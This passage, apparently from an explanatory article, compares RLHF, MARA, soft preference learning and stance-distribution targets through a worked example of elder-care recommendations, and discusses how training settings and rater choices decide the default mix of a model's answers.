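In an invented example, help at home scores 1.0 for independence and 0.3 for safety, a care home scores 0.2 and 0.9, and the reference model recommends both equally often. At β = 0.1, the trained model recommends help at home in 14% of answers when w is 0.3, 73% when w is 0.5 and 98% when w is 0.7. At β = 0.01, it nearly always recommends the care home when w is below about 0.43 and help at home when w is above that.

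Such a model is steerable even though it gives nearly the same answer every time for a given setting. It suits the daughter, who can describe her family's values, better than a researcher who wants a range of answers.

It can also miss a good compromise. For example, one option might score 1 for independence and 0 for safety, another the reverse, and a trial stay in a home 0.45 on both. The trial stay would never come first, because one of the other two options earns at least 0.5 whatever the weight. Users can also adjust only the values for which the developer trained a reward. A family whose main concern is religious duty would still have to explain it in words and rely on the model's ordinary steerability.

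### Obstacles to using these methods

MARA, soft preference learning and stance-distribution matching usually start from a model that has already been through SFT. In the Olmo 3 experiments, SFT had removed most of the variety on stories and contested values before preference training began. If an SFT model recommends a care home once in 10,000 answers, only about one in 156 batches of 64 answers will include that recommendation, and MARA can't reward an answer that doesn't appear. Developers would probably also need more varied SFT data.

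None of the papers on these methods names a commercial assistant trained with them. NVIDIA's SteerLM, at 43 billion parameters, is the closest example of a large developer using adjustable rewards, but it relies on labels and supervised training. Developers may have little reason to switch while they compare models one answer at a time, because such tests show any loss of quality but not a gain in variety.

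### Who sets the mix

The methods produce very different defaults from the same 60/40 disagreement. The table assumes that β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often.

| Method and setting | Answers that recommend the care home |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 2% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 0.2 | 12% |
| Stance target of 60/40, λ = 0.9 | 32% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 1 | 40% |
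| MARA, if both answers count as good | 50% |

None of these figures is neutral. Soft preference learning at α = 1 follows the preferences of the raters, who may be a few dozen contractors. MARA gives an unusual view as much weight as a common one once answers expressing it pass the threshold. A stance target could come from an opinion survey, but somebody would have to choose whether to survey a whole country, people who care for a parent, or older people themselves.

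Dierking and colleagues address how to make a system follow a set of principles, and leave open which principles those should be. They still had to choose targets for their experiments. One target put half of all answers at the two extremes of the scale, and the other put a fifth there. Neither put any answers at the midpoint, which includes answers that give real weight to both sides. A model trained towards either target would learn to avoid the balanced reply that sets out all the options, which may be what the daughter needs most.

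A written target has the advantage that people can see it and object to it. Under ordinary RLHF, the mix depends on β, the choice of raters and the SFT data, so a developer can end up with a 98/2 split that nobody chose.
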